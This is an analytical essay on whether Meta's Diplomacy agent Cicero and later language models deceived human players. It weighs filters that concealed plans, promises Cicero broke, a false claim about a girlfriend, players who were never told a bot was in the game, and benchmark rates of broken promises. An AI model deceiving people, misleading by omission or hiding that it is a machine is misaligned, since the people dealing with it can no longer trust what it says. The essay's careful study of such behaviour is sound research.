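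Starace and colleagues make the filter sound more thorough than it is. It ranks messages by expected score, with no separate test for disclosures to adversaries, and it drops three of eight candidates in about 15% of cases. They are also too generous to the Cicero team when they write that deception was neither the design goal nor an anticipated outcome. The team built this filter to avoid revealing compromising plans to adversaries, so they intended the concealment, even if they did not regard it as deception.

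*More Victories, Less Cooperation* notes that some top players deceive on purpose without saying anything untrue. A filter that selects among true messages can deceive in the same way. *We need to talk about Cicero* argues that the team's appeal to discretion conflicts with a claim of full honesty. The team claimed only that Cicero was "largely honest", which doesn't tell readers that the exceptions include an omission the designers wanted.

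### Abuse and manipulation

Ordinary filters for offensive language don't work in Diplomacy, where players routinely write "Let's attack France" or, after a betrayal, "Why did you stab me?" The team started with an existing list of offensive words and added hostile phrases from the game records. They also had the dialogue model complete openings such as "He's such a..." after an aggressive message, and added the insults it generated to the list.

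Brown and colleagues report that the finished lists caught three of about 1,300 raw messages, though their table of results lists four. The team found that the model seldom produced abuse in peaceful conversation but was easy to provoke. The team did not expect the lists to catch everything.

A word list would not catch a polite message that manipulates its reader. In the supplement's section on ethics, Brown and colleagues warn that a conversational agent may learn to nudge people towards its own objective, and that making a system follow someone's intentions is undesirable if those intentions are harmful. Cicero's intents contain only moves in a board game, but Brown and colleagues write that the same technique could help an agent teach someone a skill or defraud someone of money. A filter that measured success by the money obtained would favour messages that kept the victim unsuspecting,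 much as Cicero's filter favours messages that leave a centre undefended.

Meta AI's announcement of Cicero describes two open problems: how to make language models reliably follow specific intentions, and how to decide what those intentions should be. Brown and colleagues cite research on detecting machine-written text, and laws requiring bots to identify themselves in commercial or political settings, as early protections against misuse. They call for more research of this kind before anyone deploys the technology in the real world.

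## Whether Cicero was honest in play

The 2022 league tested whether Cicero could win. Cicero averaged 25.8% of the points over 40 games, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. It came second among the 19 participants who played at least five games, and it won an eight-game tournament within the league. Bakhtin and colleagues offer these results as evidence of human-level play, but they do not report the number of false messages or broken promises in those games.

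The opponents' behaviour is also weak evidence of whether Cicero was honest, partly because they did not know they were playing an AI. webDiplomacy, which hosted the league, tells its users that it takes part in AI research and that some game modes include AI agents, but nobody told these players that an agent was in their game, because the team wanted the test to be blind. After the experiments, the team told the participants, asked for their consent to publish their conversations with Cicero, and offered to put them in touch with the researchers. No message during a game suggested that a player had noticed, though one player wondered in a chat after a game whether one of Cicero's accounts was a bot. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that Cicero's mistakes went unnoticed because turns were short and people make similar mistakes. Its false statements could have gone unnoticed for the same reasons.

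The players also couldn't see each other's usernames during games, so someone who lied in one game could start the next with a clean reputation.

### The cases against Cicero

In August 2023, Park and colleagues reviewed transcripts of the games and concluded that Cicero had become "an expert liar". They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than telling the truth. This definition requires a pattern of behaviour but no intention, so Cicero could meet it even if every message matched its plan. But their most serious charge is that Cicero made a commitment it never intended to keep, which is a claim about its plan when it sent the message.

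The example comes from game 438141, in which Cicero played France. It agreed with Germany on an invasion of the North Sea, then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. It then told Germany to move in and remarked that England thought it had French support. Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind can't explain this, because Cicero made the deal with Germany before the promise to England.

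The order of the messages makes an innocent explanation harder to believe, but doesn't rule one out. Cicero's plan could have shifted towards England and back between messages. The dialogue model could also have written a promise that contradicted the plan, and the filter for such contradictions could have missed it, as it missed about a third of them in testing. Or the promise might have been about a later turn, for which Cicero's intent contained only a guess at what a person would do. The intent would have left out Germany's invasion in all of these cases, because an intent for a message to England lists only French and English moves.

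The last message to Germany is the hardest to excuse. The dialogue model received all of Cicero's conversations as input, so it could write about what England believed. Even if the promise was sincere when Cicero made it, Cicero later described England's mistake to England's enemy and did not correct it, which is at least misleading by omission. The messages and final orders don't show which French orders Cicero was planning when it wrote to England, so they don't establish that the promise was false from the start.

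In the second example, from the same game, Cicero agreed with England to create a demilitarized zone, an area that both sides keep their units out of, and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. A change of plan easily explains this. Such an agreement is also meant to last several turns, but Cicero's planner chose moves only for the current one. Park and colleagues themselves classify the case as betrayal, which they treat separately from premeditated deception.

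In the third example, Cicero, playing Austria, broke a non-aggression agreement by attacking the person playing Russia. Asked why, it answered that, "to be honest", it had expected Russia to take some guaranteed gains in Turkey and then attack Austria. To explain the attack, we need only suppose that the planner found a gain larger than the small penalty for departing from what Cicero had said. Cicero's own explanation is more doubtful, because nothing checked whether the reason it gave was the real one. Intents contain moves but no reasons, and Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that this limited Cicero's control over how it explained its actions. The planner may well have predicted a Russian attack, but the dialogue model would have produced a similar answer by imitating what people write after a betrayal.

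The claim about being on the phone with a girlfriend was false, and it imitated small talk with no plan behind it. Park and colleagues took it from a 2022 post by Emily Dinan, one of Cicero's creators, and suggest that it may have helped Cicero by making it seem human. The claim would have been odd but harmless if everyone had known which player was the bot, but in the league it supported the false belief that Cicero was human, which the researchers had chosen not to correct.

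These cases show that Cicero misled people, but not how often. Park and colleagues report finding numerous examples but print only a few, and Cicero sent 5,277 messages in the league. They also say that repeated deception helped Cicero win game 438141, which it finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. One game can't establish that the deception helped, since Cicero scored well in most of the league and might have won anyway.

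### What the team has said

The team's best-known statements on Cicero's honesty date from late 2022, so they are not replies to Park and colleagues. Alexander Miller, who helped manage the research, wrote from the MetaAI_Official account that December that Cicero might change its mind about its moves but "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents". Andrew Goff agreed in the same discussion and added that examining Cicero's internal workings showed it meant its messages when it sent them. Mike Lewis had said it was designed never to backstab intentionally. Noam Brown was more guarded in Popular Science, where he placed deception on a spectrum and said the team had filtered out its most extreme forms.

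Goff's remark deserves some weight because the team, unlike readers of the transcripts, could inspect the plans behind the messages. But he gave no figures, and the team's own tests contradict him if he meant every message. Some messages contradicted Cicero's plan when it wrote them, and the filters let a few of those through. These were also accidents, but a later change of plan doesn't explain them.

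Meta responded in May 2024. In a statement carried by FinTech Weekly, a spokesperson called Cicero "purely a research project" and said its models were trained solely to play the game. This addresses the worry that Meta might use Cicero for something else, but not whether Cicero deceived England.

Part of the disagreement is about whose intention counts, if any does. In April 2026, Starace and colleagues set intention aside and classified Cicero as deceptive by its effects, although its designers had aimed for honesty. They proposed four risk levels for research on deceptive AI, modelled on the safety levels of biology laboratories, and put Cicero on the second, "moderate risk". In their view, it gave people false beliefs about its intentions and its identity. The evidence is stronger for identity, because none of the 82 opponents was told a machine was playing, while whether a given player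 misread Cicero's plans depends on the messages in that game. Cicero's researchers chose not to tell the players, and a more truthful dialogue model would not have informed them unless it had also said what it was.

### Counting broken promises

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* provides the counts that the league results lack. Its researchers ran 24 new games, each with two to four people, and filled the remaining seats with copies of Cicero. The players were told beforehand that they would face a bot. Turns lasted ten minutes, twice as long as in the league. Before each round of negotiation, the players entered their planned moves, and they labelled each message they sent or received as truthful or a lie. Cicero couldn't label its own messages, but the researchers logged its plans.

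To compare 27,665 messages with the orders that followed, they needed to extract the promised moves automatically. They had annotators translate 8,878 utterances from earlier games into a formal notation for who does what to whom, and trained a parser on the result. If a player said or agreed that they would make a move a, and a was not among their final orders, the researchers counted a broken commitment:

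a ∉ A_final.

They counted a successful persuasion if one player suggested a move to another, who then made it without having planned it before the talks:

a ∈ A_final and a ∉ A_initial.

| Sender and recipient | Messages | Broken commitments | Share of messages | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% | 7.0% |
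| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% | 21.1% |

Per message, Cicero broke its word to people about half as often as people broke theirs to each other. This is the best evidence that tying messages to plans did some good, but the difference is much smaller when counted by player. Across the 24 games, Cicero broke about 1.3 commitments per seat and people broke about 1.4. The two measures differ because Cicero sent about 205 messages per seat in each game, against 107 for a person. If the extra messages were mostly small talk, they lowered its rate per message without making it a more reliable ally.

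The detector was also crude. In a check on about 4,800 messages, only 51% of the broken commitments it flagged were real, and it found 71% of the real ones. The comparison between Cicero and people still holds if the detector made the same errors for both, but the study doesn't establish that. The detector also missed promises that didn't name a particular move. In one game, it flagged nothing when a person playing Italy accepted an alliance with Cicero's Turkey and then deceived it.

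The count also cannot settle Park and colleagues' dispute with the Cicero team, because it does not distinguish between promises that were false from the start and unannounced changes of plan. The researchers could have tested the team's claim directly by comparing each message with the plan Cicero held when it wrote the message.

Players marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages to them as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. But they were bad at spotting lies. They labelled 45 of their own messages to other people as lies, and the recipients caught five of them. Knowing that a bot was present may also have made players more suspicious, and by the end of a game most could tell which players were Cicero.

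People also lied more readily to Cicero than to each other. The study reports that 3.7% of all human messages were lies to Cicero and 0.6% were lies to other people. People sent more than twice as many messages to Cicero, so it is fairer to divide the lies by the messages sent to each. That gives 5.3% for Cicero and 2.0% for other people, a smaller relative gap. The researchers think players assumed that Cicero would not hold a grudge. The assumption was reasonable, because the model that estimated Cicero's expected score did not take the conversations as input.

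Jonathan May, one of the researchers, gave a harsher verdict. *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, an article by Lee from May's institute, quotes him as calling what Cicero says over a game "garbage" and "not reflective of what it's actually doing". If he meant its concrete promises, the 0.8% rate is hard to reconcile with that, even allowing for the ones the detector missed. His description fits better if he meant Cicero's talk of alliances and long-term plans, which was based on imitation and which the detector couldn't check.

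### Whether it won by cooperating

Bakhtin and colleagues present Cicero as an agent that succeeded by coordinating and negotiating with people. The 24 later games are clearer evidence that it succeeded than that it succeeded for this reason. Cicero won 20 of them, but it held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if all the players had been equally good. Its supply centre counts are stronger evidence of success. It finished with an average of 7.9 centres as Austria, where people averaged 1.0, and 6.9 as Turkey, where people averaged 1.1. But as Italy, which requires careful coordination of armies and fleets, it averaged 4.1 to their 3.9.

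Cicero and the human players each tried to persuade others in roughly 8% of their messages, but people succeeded with each other twice as often as Cicero did with them. Persuasion therefore can't explain Cicero's lead.

The researchers then tested how much Cicero needed to talk. They ran 180 games with copies of Cicero in all seven seats, only three of which could send messages. In 60 games, those three used ordinary language. In another 60, only their messages about game actions got through. In the last 60, the program replaced their messages with random ones from old games, matched by sender, recipient and year. Sending only messages about actions worked best, adding 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). By comparison, playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres.

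Cicero's words made little difference against other copies of Cicero, although the interval includes a gain of almost one centre. People might react differently, because a neighbour who gets nonsense in reply to a serious offer may well attack. A copy of Cicero has been trained to give much more weight to the board. The experiment shows that Cicero could play well without meaningful conversation, but not that it could have won the league that way.

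Other evidence also suggests that Cicero won through tactics. Even in the league, it coordinated fewer supported moves with other players than people did. The team had also already built Diplodocus, a very strong agent for the game without dialogue. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Markus Zijlstra, a Diplomacy expert and one of Cicero's co-authors, recalls playing Austria against Diplodocus. Playing Italy, it moved into one of his home centres early on, which experienced players would often take as an act of war, and it still ended the game in an extremely strong position. Cicero probably needed to talk well enough for people to work with it, and then won mostly by choosing better moves.

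### Whether honesty helped

Goff and Brown both say that Cicero did better as it became more honest. Goff told Vice this is because a player who hears the truth about an attack will also believe a later promise not to attack.

These observations come from development, and the versions differed in more than honesty. The filters that stopped Cicero from contradicting its plans were added alongside others that removed nonsense and blunders, and removing either could have improved its results. The early, more deceptive versions may also have been bad at lying, as Lerer's explanation suggests.

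A proper test would keep the planner and the nonsense filters fixed, change only how closely the messages follow the plan, and randomly assign the versions to games with people. Dinan's answer through the MetaAI_Official account makes clear that the team ran no such test. Their simulated games can't replace it, because copies of Cicero, unlike people, don't resent being lied to.

General language models have since played Diplomacy without Cicero's built-in link from plan to message. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a model first negotiates and then picks its orders in a separate step. Nothing forces the orders to match what the model has just said. The researchers took eight games for each of four models, and used one copy of GPT-4o to identify promises and another to judge whether the next orders kept them. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash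 broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51.2%.

These rates aren't comparable to Cicero's 0.8%, which is a share of all messages, most of which promised nothing. They also include mistakes as well as betrayals. The models broke between 66% and 76% of their promises to support another player's unit, but only 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral. Duffy and colleagues interpret this difference as strategic, since keeping a promise of support ties up a unit. But the models also often got support orders wrong, and the judges counted a failure to act as a broken promise.

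Treachery didn't clearly raise these models' scores either. Every's *AI Diplomacy*, a June 2025 article about the same project, says in its subtitle that the most successful models learned to lie, deceive and betray. But in the benchmark that Duffy and colleagues published two months later, Kimi K2, which broke the most promises of the four, scored 40.6, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which broke the fewest, scored 39.5, a difference well within the margin of error. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, at 41.2, while staying on good terms with the other players. Its lead over Kimi K2 grew from 0.65 to 3.1 points when the researchers switched off communication. They suggest that o3's good relationships had made it reluctant to take territory from its allies. If they are right, being a good ally can lower a player's score, and honesty would be the better strategy, as Goff believes, only if the allies gave enough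 in return.
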